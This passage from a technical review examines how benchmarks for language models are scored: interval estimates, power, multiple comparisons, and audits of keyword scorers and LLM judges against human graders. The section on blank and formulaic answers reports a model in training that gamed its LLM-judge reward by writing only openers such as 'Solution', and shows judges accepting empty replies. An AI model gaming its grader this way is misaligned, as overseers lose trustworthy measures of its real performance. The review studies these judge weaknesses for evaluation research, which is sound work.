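For 20 correct answers out of 20, this gives 84% to 100%. The second is a Bayesian interval, which assumes at first that all accuracies are equally likely and then updates on the results. After *s* correct answers out of *n*, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s). The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution, here 84% to 99.9%. The Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method, contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time but is usually wider than necessary. For grouped or paired data, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian models that represent the grouping or pairing directly, and they supply code.

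The simulations favour the Bayesian intervals somewhat, because they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the intervals assume. When the researchers changed the distribution, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the normal ones. At 100 questions, the normal interval's coverage falls 2.5 percentage points short, which is a smaller problem than ignored grouping or unequal scorer error. The shortfall mostly disappears with several hundred questions. In Kotawala's simulations of paired tests on 500 questions, all five tests had false-positive rates within 1.1 percentage points of the intended 5%.

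Sample-size formulas use the same normal approximation, so they are least reliable when they recommend a small sample. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) found this in tests for leaked benchmark questions and advises simulating the planned test instead. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) describe this method in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. The researcher assumes an effect and a discordant share, generates thousands of data sets that fit those assumptions, and runs the planned test on each. The power is the share of data sets with a significant result in the right direction. The simulation can also include scorer errors or repeated samples, for which a formula may be hard to find.

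### Many comparisons at once

With a 5% significance level, a researcher who makes 20 comparisons where there is no true difference should expect one significant result. The Holm correction guards against this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. It multiplies the smallest p-value (the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference) by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one less than that number, and so on.

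In July 2026, Chandrahas applied it to the scores of nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Without the correction, all three would have been significant, with p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. Chandrahas had to treat the models' answers as unrelated because only their overall scores were public. A paired test on the individual answers would probably find more of the gaps significant.

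Kotawala had the individual answers and applied a stricter standard: a benchmark should have enough questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. On MMLU-Pro, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten failed this standard, and six failed after allowing for grouping by subject. A statistically significant gap can also fail. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, two models differed by 0.46 points over 10,042 questions. The χ² version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact version gave 0.054, but the benchmark had only about half the questions needed to detect such a gap reliably.

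An interpretability experiment can involve as many comparisons as a leaderboard. Testing steering at ten layers with five strengths each makes 50 comparisons, and the correction for multiple comparisons should include all of them, even if the paper reports only the best result.

### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

Low power makes an experiment likely to miss a real effect and to overstate any effect it does find. Card and colleagues consider a test with 500 questions, a true gain of 2 points and 10% of pairs discordant. For McNemar's test to reach significance, one model must win about 14 more of the 50 discordant pairs than the other, which is a gain of 2.8 points. A measured gain of 2 points is therefore not significant, and any significant gain overstates the true gain by at least 40%. In their simulations, the power was about 25% and significant results overstated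 the true effect by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 questions, the power was nearly 80% and the factor was 1.1.

At very low power, a significant result may even show an effect in the wrong direction. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a 2014 calculation by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin for a study with 6% power. Significant results from such a study would exaggerate the effect 9.7-fold on average, and 24% of them would have the wrong sign.

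If researchers publish mainly significant results, the published effects will be too large, and follow-up studies that rely on them will be too small. Suppose a team reads of a gain of 3.8 points, when the true gain is 2, and plans a replication with 80% power to detect 3.8. Using the formula for paired data, the team calculates that it needs about 540 questions, which would give the replication only slightly more power than the original study. If the replication finds no significant effect, the team may wrongly conclude that the effect does not exist. The team can avoid this error by planning for the smallest effect that would matter.

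Selecting the best of many results exaggerates that result, even without a significance test. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate that the top score among 173 systems on SWE-bench Verified, 79.2%, is 0.9 points too high because the leading system probably benefited from luck as well as ability. Seven of the 13 increases in the record during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

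The same thing happens when a researcher tries many layers and steering strengths and reports the highest accuracy. Xu and colleagues measured the excess by ranking systems on half of the questions and scoring them again on the other half, where the winner's score was off by 2.38 points on average. An interpretability researcher can similarly choose the layer and strength on one set of questions and measure the effect on another. The sample sizes in the table then apply only to the second set.

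## Scorers compared with human graders

Researchers measure how often a scorer is wrong on real answers by having people grade the same answers. In 2023, two teams each did this for keyword scorers and LLM judges, and both found that the errors depended heavily on how the answers were written.

### The same model with two prompts

Kamalloo and colleagues collected answers from 12 systems to 301 questions from Natural Questions. Ten of the systems searched Wikipedia and gave short answers. The other two used OpenAI's language model InstructGPT, which answered from memory with either no examples in the prompt (zero-shot) or 64 sample questions with answers (few-shot).

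Two of the researchers graded all 1,490 distinct question-answer pairs. They could use a search engine but did not know which system an answer came from or whether it was a reference answer. They disagreed on 13.6% of the pairs, and a third person's vote settled those. InstructGPT also served as the LLM judge and was given the reference answer.

| System | Exact match | LLM judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
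| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6% | 77.1% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9% | 67.8% | 75.8% |
| EMDR² (best system by exact match) | 53.2% | 68.4% | 73.1% |
| DPR (worst search-based system) | 45.9% | 55.1% | 58.8% |

Human graders found that adding examples to the prompt raised InstructGPT's accuracy by 4.4 points. Exact match showed a gain of 21.3 points, and the language-model judge showed a loss of 9.3. Without the examples, the model's answers tended to be long statements with additional information, which exact match almost always marks wrong and the judge too readily marked correct. The change of prompt alone caused the unequal scorer error described earlier.

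Across all 12 systems, exact match rejected 493 answers that people accepted. About half (50.3%) gave a reference answer in other words, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar". Another 20.6% answered questions with many valid answers, only some of which the dataset listed. For example, one question asked for a government monopoly, but its list of answers omitted the US Postal Service. Another 15.0% were either more or less specific than the reference, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". Ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers caused about 14% of the rejections.

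Only about a tenth of the 493 misses were explanatory sentences that contained the reference answer, so contains matching would have left many of them uncorrected. The InstructGPT judge reduced the number of misses to 149, and the GPT-4 judge reduced it to 137. Both judges recognised most rewordings, but they did little better than exact match when the question was ambiguous or the reference was wrong.

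The InstructGPT judge's main weakness was accepting invented details. Human graders rejected 86 of InstructGPT's zero-shot answers, 47 of which contained claims that no source supported. For example, when asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, InstructGPT gave a detailed account of Jack Nicholson's win, which came in 1976. The InstructGPT judge accepted 30 of these 47 answers, so its specificity on zero-shot answers was at most 56/86, or 0.65. GPT-4 accepted 9 of the 47. InstructGPT was grading its own answers, which may have made it more lenient.

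These errors changed the ranking of the systems. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, was only 0.23 between the exact-match and human rankings, compared with 0.75 between the judge's and human rankings.

Reference answers written as regular expressions did better. On 444 questions from CuratedTREC, they ranked seven systems in the same order as human graders did, except that the two versions of InstructGPT were swapped. They still understated accuracy by 9.9 points on average. InstructGPT scored higher than the best statistical system from a 2002 competition on the same questions only when people graded the answers.

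### A judge that ranked the best system last

*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) covered more answers, almost 25,000 from five systems, to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The marked answers form a dataset called EVOUNA. The researchers marked the answers themselves, judging each against the reference, even in some cases where the reference contained a factual error. A second person marked 500 answers from each system on each dataset, and agreement between the two markers, measured by kappa, was 0.86 to 0.92 on Natural Questions and 0.97 to 1.00 on TriviaQA.

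The table gives the results for 3,020 questions from Natural Questions. The keyword scorer used exact match for DPR + FiD, a search-based system with short answers, and contains matching for the other four systems. The LLM judge was GPT-3.5. The sensitivities are calculated from the published scores and agreement rates. The human total minus a scorer's total gives the scorer's misses minus its false acceptances, and the share of disagreements gives the sum of the two.

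| System | People | Keyword score | Keyword sensitivity | Judge's score | Judge's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR + FiD | 68.9% | 59.2% | 0.85 | 67.3% | 0.94 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5% | 50.7% | 0.77 | 58.8% | 0.83 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 73.0% | 57.9% | 0.76 | 63.0% | 0.81 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 78.8% | 61.8% | 0.78 | 66.2% | 0.80 |
| Bing Chat | 79.9% | 65.4% | 0.80 | 54.1% | 0.65 |

The judge ranked Bing Chat last, although people ranked it first. It recognised 94% of the correct short answers from DPR + FiD but only 65% of the correct answers from Bing Chat, which contained extra information and unusual formatting. Wang and colleagues had already removed Bing Chat's source markers and its closing questions to the user, because the judge might have answered those questions instead of grading.

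As a judge, InstructGPT scored long answers too high, whereas GPT-3.5 scored them too low. Long answers make a judge less reliable, but the direction of the error depends on the judge, its prompt and the answers.

Changing the prompt helped on some answers and hurt on others. Asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step raised its agreement with human graders from 69.5% to 80.4% on Bing Chat's answers, but lowered it from 93.6% to 90.2% on DPR + FiD's. A separate prompt that asked for reasons cut agreement on Bing Chat's answers to 55.6%. The judge also made plain mistakes, such as accepting Bidhan Chandra Roy as the first chief minister of West Bengal when the reference answer was Prafulla Chandra Ghosh.

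The paper concludes that no scorer ranked the systems as people did, but it gives two conflicting sets of human scores. The set in the table fits the published agreement rates. In the other set, GPT-3.5 scores 70.3% on Natural Questions, 19.6 points above its keyword score. That gap is impossible if people and the keyword scorer disagreed on only 15.2% of its answers. Compared with the human scores in the table, the keyword scorer swapped one pair of neighbours on Natural Questions, DPR + FiD and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, and ranked the systems in the same order as people did on TriviaQA.

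### Thirteen scorers on TriviaQA

Thakur and colleagues wanted a test on which people rarely disagree, so that any disagreement between a scorer and a person would probably be the scorer's error. They chose 400 TriviaQA questions and had nine models answer them: base and chat versions of three Llama-2 models and of Mistral 7B, plus GPT-4 Turbo. Three people marked 1,200 answers and on average agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time. After that, one person marked each answer. The 13 scorers they tested were 11 LLM judges, exact match and contains matching.

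They measured agreement with Scott's pi, which has the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Kappa uses each rater's own rate of "correct" verdicts, while pi uses the average of the two rates. When a judge is too lenient, kappa's estimate of chance agreement is lower than pi's, so kappa gives the judge a higher score. The two measures are nearly equal when the raters give similar numbers of "correct" verdicts. For the legal judge discussed earlier, both are 0.74.

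Human graders had a pi of 96 with the majority verdict, where 100 is perfect agreement. The best judges, Llama-3 70B, Llama-3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo, reached 87 or 88, while contains matching reached 64 and exact match about 32. These differences were much less visible in raw agreement. Llama-3 8B agreed with people on more than 80% of answers, but its pi was only 59. Judges with over 90% raw agreement sometimes missed a model's true score by more than 10 points, while those with a pi above 80 were within about 5.

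To measure leniency, Thakur and colleagues assumed that a judge gives the right verdict with a fixed probability and otherwise guesses, with some bias towards "correct". Under this assumption, the fixed probability equals Youden's J, and the published estimates can be converted into sensitivity and specificity:

| Judge | Scott's pi | J | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 88 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
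| GPT-4 Turbo | 87 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Llama-2 70B | 69 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B | 66 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| JudgeLM 7B | 65 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.94 |

Most judges accepted nearly every correct answer and differed mainly in how many wrong ones they also accepted. JudgeLM, a model trained specifically for grading, was the exception.

The wrong answers that the judge models accepted were often incomplete. The grading guidelines treated an underspecified answer as wrong, such as "December" when the reference was "December 20". In a sample of answers from Llama-2 7B, GPT-4 Turbo correctly rejected 98.3% of those that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of underspecified answers. Llama-3 70B rejected 96.6% and 23.3%, respectively.

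With more detailed instructions, the three best judges agreed slightly more with human graders, but most of the weaker judges agreed less, perhaps because they could not follow so many rules at once. Several smaller judges also changed their verdicts when the reference answers appeared in a different order.

Thakur and colleagues then tested the judges on answers whose correct verdict was certain. One set copied a reference answer word for word. The others answered every question with "Yes", with "Sure", or by repeating the question. The judges usually rejected the repeated questions, but some judges accepted many of the "Yes" and "Sure" answers, and several failed to accept all of the copied references. Llama-2 70B did badly even though it agreed fairly well with people on real answers. The researchers suggest that when an answer has nothing to do with the question, the judge may grade one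 of the reference answers in the prompt instead. An audit of ordinary answers would be unlikely to reveal this fault, because ordinary models seldom answer a trivia question with "Sure", though a model damaged by an intervention might.

### Why a poor scorer can rank models well

Contains matching agreed with people on individual answers much less than the best judges did, yet it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. With nine models, swapping two adjacent models in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation to 0.98. Mistral 7B, another mediocre judge, reached 0.98. Both ranked the models about as well as GPT-4 Turbo did and better than the best Llama judges.

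According to the formula for measured accuracy, if sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model and J is above zero, the measured score rises with true accuracy. The scorer then ranks the models correctly, even if all its scores are far too low. In EVOUNA's TriviaQA results, for example, the keyword scorer's sensitivity was between 0.90 and 0.91 for all five systems, and it ranked them correctly.

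On Natural Questions, the share of correct answers that keyword matching recognised varied more between systems. Exact match recognised 85% of the correct answers from DPR + FiD, while contains matching recognised 76% of those from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). As a result, ChatGPT scored 1.3 points below DPR + FiD under keyword matching but 4.1 points above it under human grading. Contains matching ranked the four systems it scored in the same order as the human graders did, but the gaps between them differed. Bing Chat led ChatGPT (GPT-4) by 1.1 points under human grading and by 3.6 under contains matching.

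When two models are close in true accuracy, a small difference in the scorer's error rates on their answers can change their ranking. For example, if J is 0.75 and the models' true accuracies are 60% and 62%, the better model loses its measured lead when the scorer's sensitivity is 2.5 points lower on its answers.

The models that Thakur and colleagues tested were comparatively easy to rank. They ranged from Llama-2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, so many of the gaps between them were large. Every prompt included five short sample answers, and the chat models were also told to reply in a few words, which kept the answers similar in style. Even so, many judges had trouble ordering the weaker models, and Gemma 2B, as a judge, scored some models higher than the human graders did and others much lower. A rank correlation of 0.99 under these conditions is weak support for using contains matching to detect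 a 2-point effect of steering, especially if steering makes the answers longer.

### Audits of newer judges

Agreement with human graders still varied widely in four audits from 2025 and 2026. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, checked a GPT-4o judge on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested GPT-5.6-Sol on obscure facts for which reputable sources give two different answers. *Beyond Case Law*, the source of the legal judge, is about South Korean fire-safety regulations. Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, used GPT-5.4 to grade a university chatbot that answers questions about postponing exams.

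| Audit | Kappa between people | Kappa between judge and people | Judge's average compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.81 and 0.73 | – |
| Pan and colleagues | – | 0.82–0.88 | 0.9 to 2.0 points higher |
| *Beyond Case Law* | – | 0.74 | 9.9 points lower |
| Farinas and colleagues, compressed model | 0.60 | 0.14 | 10 points higher |
| Farinas and colleagues, full-precision model | – | 0.46 | – |

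The exam-policy kappas count two close marks as partial agreement. The 10-point figure is a difference of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 2, converted to a 100-point scale.

Pan and colleagues had three graduate students mark whether answers from four leading models contained both documented answers, one of them, or neither. The language-model judge gave every model a slightly higher share of complete answers than the students did, but ranked the models in the same order. GPT-5.6-Sol led Claude Opus 4.8 by 1.5 percentage points according to the students and by 2.6 according to the judge. The judge exceeded the students' share by the most on GPT-5.6-Sol's own answers, though a difference this small may be due to chance.

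Ibrahim and colleagues used their judge in an experiment structured like a steering study. They trained five models to write more warmly and found that the share of wrong answers rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. To check the judge, two of the researchers marked 235 answers from models with different levels of warmth. The published agreement rates combine all these answers, so they do not show whether the judge was equally accurate on warm and ordinary ones.

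The judge was prompted to accept an answer if any part of it agreed with the reference. Warm answers were shorter on average (734 characters versus 877), so they had less room to include something correct. The estimated effect was still 7.0 points after the researchers controlled for length, so length alone does not explain it. Other features of warm writing could also have affected the judge.

The legal questions come from people who petitioned South Korea's National Fire Agency, and a correct answer may have to combine several regulations. One person asked whether an outdoor corridor counts towards a building's floor area. The fire-safety decree refers to floor area, but a decree on buildings defines it. Grading these answers takes more judgment than checking a name or a date, because an answer can reach the right conclusion and still omit part of the official reasoning.

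Grading also depended on discretion in the exam-policy study. Three people marked the chatbot's answers to 43 questions from 0 to 2 for correctness, and all three gave the same mark on only 56% of them. The judge matched the human consensus on 18 of the 43. This rose to 30 of 43 when the researchers ran the full-precision version of the chatbot's language model on another service.

People gave the full-precision version an average mark of 1.43, compared with 1.24 for the compressed one, and marked it higher on 20 questions and lower on 8. An exact sign test on those 28 questions gives a p-value of 0.036. The judge's averages were 1.48 (over three runs) and 1.44, so it missed most of the improvement because it marked the compressed version too generously. Farinas and colleagues could not isolate what caused the improvement in human marks, because the two versions also ran on different software.

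These newer judges agree well with people on short factual answers. Kappa ranged from 0.73 to 0.88 in the audits by Ibrahim and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues, in line with Han and colleagues' results. Those two audits and the one by Farinas and colleagues did not include a keyword scorer, so they cannot show how much these judges improve on contains matching.

### Errors that human grading can miss

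Human graders also make mistakes. When the scorer disagrees with a mistaken grade, an audit counts the disagreement as the scorer's error, and when the scorer makes the same mistake, the audit misses it. Ibrahim and colleagues' two graders agreed with each other on 95.7% of answers, while the judge agreed with one of them on 90.2% and with the other on 86.0%. The judge's apparent error rate was therefore 9.8% or 14.0%, depending on which grader's marks were treated as correct.

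The graders' task also varies between studies. Kamalloo and colleagues' graders used a search engine to look for the true answer, so a wrong reference answer counted against exact match. In EVOUNA, graders compared answers with the reference, so a scorer that followed a wrong reference could still agree with the graders. In both studies, and in Ibrahim and colleagues' audit, the researchers did the grading themselves. Kamalloo and colleagues reduced the risk of bias by hiding which system had written each answer.

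High agreement on one dataset may not carry over to another, because a scorer's error rates depend on the kinds of wrong answers it scores. GPT-4 Turbo had a high specificity on TriviaQA largely because most wrong answers there named the wrong person or thing. If steering made a model vaguer, so that it wrote "in the 1960s" instead of a wrong year, more of its wrong answers would be the kind GPT-4 Turbo usually accepted. The same judge would then have a lower specificity.

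Most audits are also too small to rule out a modest bias. When people and a scorer mark the same *n* answers and disagree on a share *D* of them, the 95% interval for the scorer's average bias is roughly ±1.96 × √(D/n). With 235 answers and 10% disagreement, the interval is ±4 percentage points. Narrowing it to ±2 points takes about 960 answers. Even with Thakur and colleagues' 400 answers per model, the interval is about ±2.3 points for a judge as good as GPT-4 Turbo.

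Comparing two conditions requires a larger audit because the bias in each is uncertain. If half of Ibrahim and colleagues' 235 audited answers came from warm models, the interval for the difference in bias would be at least ±8 points, which is larger than the 7.4-point effect they were measuring. At 10% disagreement, narrowing that interval to ±2 points would take about 1,900 audited answers per condition, assuming the audited questions differ between conditions.

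## Scorers tested with altered answers and repeated runs

Researchers can investigate why a scorer errs with controlled tests, in which they change one thing in an answer and score it again. Comparing the scorer with human graders shows how often it errs on the answers that models happen to give, but seldom shows why. In a controlled test, the verdict should change if the edit makes a correct answer false, and stay the same if the edit affects only style or if the researchers rescore the answer unchanged.

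### Answers with known amounts of damage

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025) added errors to correct answers step by step in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* ("Can we trust the judges?"). They took 100 questions from Natural Questions whose reference answers were passages of 250 to 700 characters. A language model paraphrased each passage to make version A0. A parser then picked out factual details such as dates and quantities, skipping any that shared words with the question, and the model ranked them by importance. The researchers divided the top 80% into four groups and had the model falsify one more group at each step, producing versions A1 to A4.

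In a passage about US Independence Day, A1 moves the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, A2 also changes the year to 1781, A3 turns the federal holiday into an unofficial event, and A4 has the colonies escape Spanish rule.

The study compared two ways of scoring the resulting 500 texts. In direct judging, a model rated the whole text for factual accuracy. In claim-based scoring, a model split the text and the reference into separate claims, and a second step checked which claims agreed. The RAGAS library used GPT-4o-mini for both steps, while the researchers' variant used a small model trained to recognise entailment for the second. A perfect scorer would have a correlation of −1 between damage and score. If a scorer swapped one pair of neighbours in the ranking of five versions, Kendall's tau would be −0.8.

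| Scorer | Pearson correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judging, six open-weight models | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| Direct judging, Llama 3.3 70B only | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Claims, Llama 3.3 70B with entailment model | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Claims, RAGAS with GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |

Claim-based scores reflected the extent of the alterations better than the judge's scores did, even when the same Llama model was the judge in one method and split answers into claims in the other. The average RAGAS score fell from 1 to about 0.2, close to the share of facts left unchanged.

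The test favours scorers that count claims, because it measures damage by the number of false facts and not by whether the text answers the question. The question for the Independence Day passage was whom the United States won its independence from, and versions A1 to A3 still mention "British rule". A program that looks for "British" would accept A0 to A3 and reject A4. All five verdicts are right for the question, but they don't reflect the false statements introduced in A1 to A3.

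### Hedged answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) changed the tone of 2,000 GPT-4 and Bing Chat answers from the EVOUNA dataset without changing their facts. GPT-4o added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "I am confident that", and five judges who were given the reference answer marked every version. The table shows the results for GPT-4's 1,000 answers, of which 844 were correct. The last column applies the published rates to that mix of correct and incorrect answers.

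| Judge | Correct answers accepted, plain → hedged | Wrong answers accepted, plain → hedged | Change in measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% → 73.7% | 17.9% → 11.4% | −17 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% → 88.5% | 8.3% → 11.5% | +2 points |
| Llama-3 70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 32.1% → 23.8% | −4 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% → 77.4% | 14.7% → 10.2% | −5 points |
| Llama-3 8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 53.2% → 12.8% | −46 points |

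The true accuracy is 84.4% throughout, so with GPT-4o as judge, a treatment that only made the model sound less certain would seem to lower its accuracy by 17 points. Hedging barely affected human graders, who gave the right verdict on 87.3% of plain answers and 87.0% of hedged ones in samples of 100 answers. Confident phrases affected the judges much less than hedging did, lowering their acceptance of correct answers by at most 5 points.

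These judges are old, and the effect of hedging also depended on the answers. On Bing Chat's correct answers, hedging lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate by only 6.6 points. Still, a newer judge needs the same test before anyone uses it to compare a cautious model with a confident one.

### Cues that have nothing to do with the answer

*Inside the Unfair Judge*, by Xu, Li and colleagues (July 2026), tested seven kinds of surface cue. Seven judges scored answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks on a scale of 1 to 10. Each cue had a favourable and an unfavourable version, such as a note that 92% of reviewers found the answer helpful or that 87% found it unhelpful.

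Unfavourable cues lowered the average score by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1, the least affected judge, and by 0.94 for Qwen3-14B, the most affected. Favourable cues had little effect. With Llama-3.1-8B as judge, the "unhelpful" note lowered the score by 1.56 points, and even the "helpful" note lowered it by nearly half a point. A claim that someone had carefully revised the answer raised the score by about 0.8 points.

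The researchers also found a direction in a judge's activations that separated answers with an unfavourable cue from plain ones. Adding it while the judge read a plain answer reproduced the low scores, and subtracting it while the judge read an answer with the cue largely restored the normal ones. Random directions of the same size had far less effect.

The judges in this study saw no reference answer, so they rated general quality. A model's answer to a trivia question also rarely includes reviewers' opinions of that answer. Tone is the cue closest to what steering might change, and an unfavourable tone lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by only 0.07.

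### Blank and formulaic answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that stopped solving problems during training and wrote only short openers such as "Solution". The LLM judge that supplied the training reward kept marking these openers as correct, although it had the reference answer.

They then gave a range of judges ten empty replies, including a blank space, a colon and "Thought process:". On a set of factual and common-sense questions, Llama-3 70B accepted about two thirds of these replies on average, GPT-4o about a tenth, and Claude 4 fewer than 1%. Larger judges did not always accept fewer. Qwen2.5-72B accepted about half, while its 7B version accepted only 9%. Asking for reasoning or taking a majority vote did not reliably help, but removing the question from the grading prompt did.

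This error, like the errors on Thakur and colleagues' planted answers, matters most when a treatment breaks the model. Strong steering, for example, can reduce a model's output to fragments. If a judge accepted those fragments, its scores would not show the damage.

### Judges that disagree with the reference answer

Lee and colleagues tested 13 judges on four question sets. For each question, they prepared a true reference, a false reference, and a one-sentence answer matching each. This gives four pairings of reference and answer. The judge should accept an answer only when it matches the reference in the prompt.

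GPT-4o gave the right verdict 98.5% of the time with true references from the science dataset SciQ, but 49.8% of the time with false references drawn at random from other questions. A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, and the judges' most common error was to reject an answer that matched the false reference. More plausible false references lowered GPT-4o's accuracy less, from 99.1% to 77.1%.

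GPT-5 fell only slightly with random references, from 97.6% to 95.3%. Larger size alone did not help judges, but reasoning may explain part of the difference between them, since Qwen3-30B fell to 49.3% and its reasoning version only to 85.2%.

The judges' own beliefs seem to be the cause, since the drop almost vanished when the false reference was an answer the judge itself had given. Instructions helped only partly. The prompt in *VerifyBench* tells the judge to rely on the reference and not to verify the answer on its own. When Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o firmer instructions, its drop on SciQ with random references shrank from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason increased the drop to 66.2 points but reduced it when the references were plausible.

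*Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o tended to favour its own knowledge when grading. It warns that stronger models may be worse, because GPT-5.2 had the most trouble answering questions when a text contradicted its own knowledge. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a grader, and their result goes against that warning.

In an ordinary question set, few reference answers contradict what a good judge has learned, so this error changes the total score only slightly. It becomes serious when researchers deliberately choose false reference answers.

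### Judges grading their own model family

A judge may give its own answers high scores because it is biased or because the answers are good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates the two by subtracting a trusted outside judgment of each answer from the judge's score. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026) uses other judges as the comparison. Eight models each ranked eight answers to medical questions, including one of their own. Judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked them (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26), and knowing which model wrote the answer did not explain the bias.

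Judges' bias towards their own answers varies between models and between tests. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high, older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

These findings concern the quality of open-ended answers, and there is little evidence for short factual answers marked against a reference. InstructGPT accepted many of its own invented details in tests by Kamalloo and colleagues, and GPT-5.6-Sol marked its own answers slightly generously in tests by Pan and colleagues, but neither study was designed to isolate self-preference. The bias is probably smaller when the judge has a reference, because there is less room for taste.

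In a steering experiment, the same model writes both the steered and unsteered answers, so any leniency from a judge in the same model family largely cancels if it applies equally to both sets. But it may not apply equally. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that earlier studies linked self-preference to text that is predictable to the judge. If steering makes the model's text less predictable, a judge from the same family could score the steered answers less leniently. Using a judge from another family avoids this problem.

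### The same answer judged twice

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. On all three benchmarks, the judges chose the better of two answers, and none graded factual accuracy against a reference. Most of the data are preferences, though one benchmark, JudgeBench, labels its pairs by objective correctness.

They measured test-retest reliability, a judge's agreement with itself when it sees the same items again, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also showed each pair of answers in both orders. A fair judge would pick the first answer half the time, so they measured position bias as the distance from one half. Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192, meaning it chose one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. Despite Qwen's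 high reliability, its kappa with the correct labels on JudgeBench was only 0.29.

A judge that marks one answer at a time cannot favour the first of two answers, but it can still make other errors consistently. Measuring test-retest reliability would not reveal that GPT-4o rejects hedged answers, because GPT-4o would reject them again on the second run.

Other judges do vary between runs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on the same pairs of answers, with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the benchmark. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the rate was about 5%, but the flips nearly cancelled out in the totals, and none of the ten candidate models changed from winning to losing against the baseline. Two noisier Claude Sonnet judges changed their top three or top five in about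 half of the comparisons between runs.

Temperature accounts for some of the variation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small GPT models compare 29 closely matched pairs of answers. At temperature 1, 13.3% and 13.9% of verdicts differed from the judge's usual one. Lowering the temperature to 0 reduced these figures to 2.8% and 7.9%. Temperature has less effect on lasting biases. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found two Qwen3 judges about equally inconsistent at every temperature from 0.1 to 0.9, and interprets this as a sign that its measures capture stable traits of the judge.

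### Changes of prompt and version

Rewording a judge's prompt can affect its verdict more than rerunning the same prompt. In Yagubyan's tests, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. The tests deliberately used pairs of answers that were close, so verdicts on clear-cut factual answers should be less sensitive to wording.

Replacing a judge with its successor can shift every score. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges mark student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer models. Scores shifted in all five pairs, in one case by 133 points out of 1,000. A school that switched judges this way between two years would have seen a large change in scores even if its students' writing had stayed the same.

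Scores do not shift in a reliable direction when the judge model is updated. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied three updates with a fixed set of research proposals. The new Qwen judge was more lenient than the old one, and the new Gemma judge may have been stricter. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each. Rewording the prompt restored only part of the spread in scores. Adjusting the scores can easily correct a constant shift in leniency, but it cannot recover differences between proposals that received the same score.

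Researchers can detect such changes by rescoring a fixed set of answers at intervals. *Who Drifted* (2026) builds a formal test on this idea. The answers and their human marks never change, so any change in the scores must come from the judge. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 fixed essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts. A simpler precaution for a steering experiment is to score both conditions with the same judge version and prompt, in mixed order, on the same day.

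### Keyword scorers under the same tests

A keyword scorer's rules determine its results, so its scores for altered answers and repeated runs can be predicted without an experiment. Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia and the reference answer is "Canberra".

| Reply | Right verdict | Contains | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
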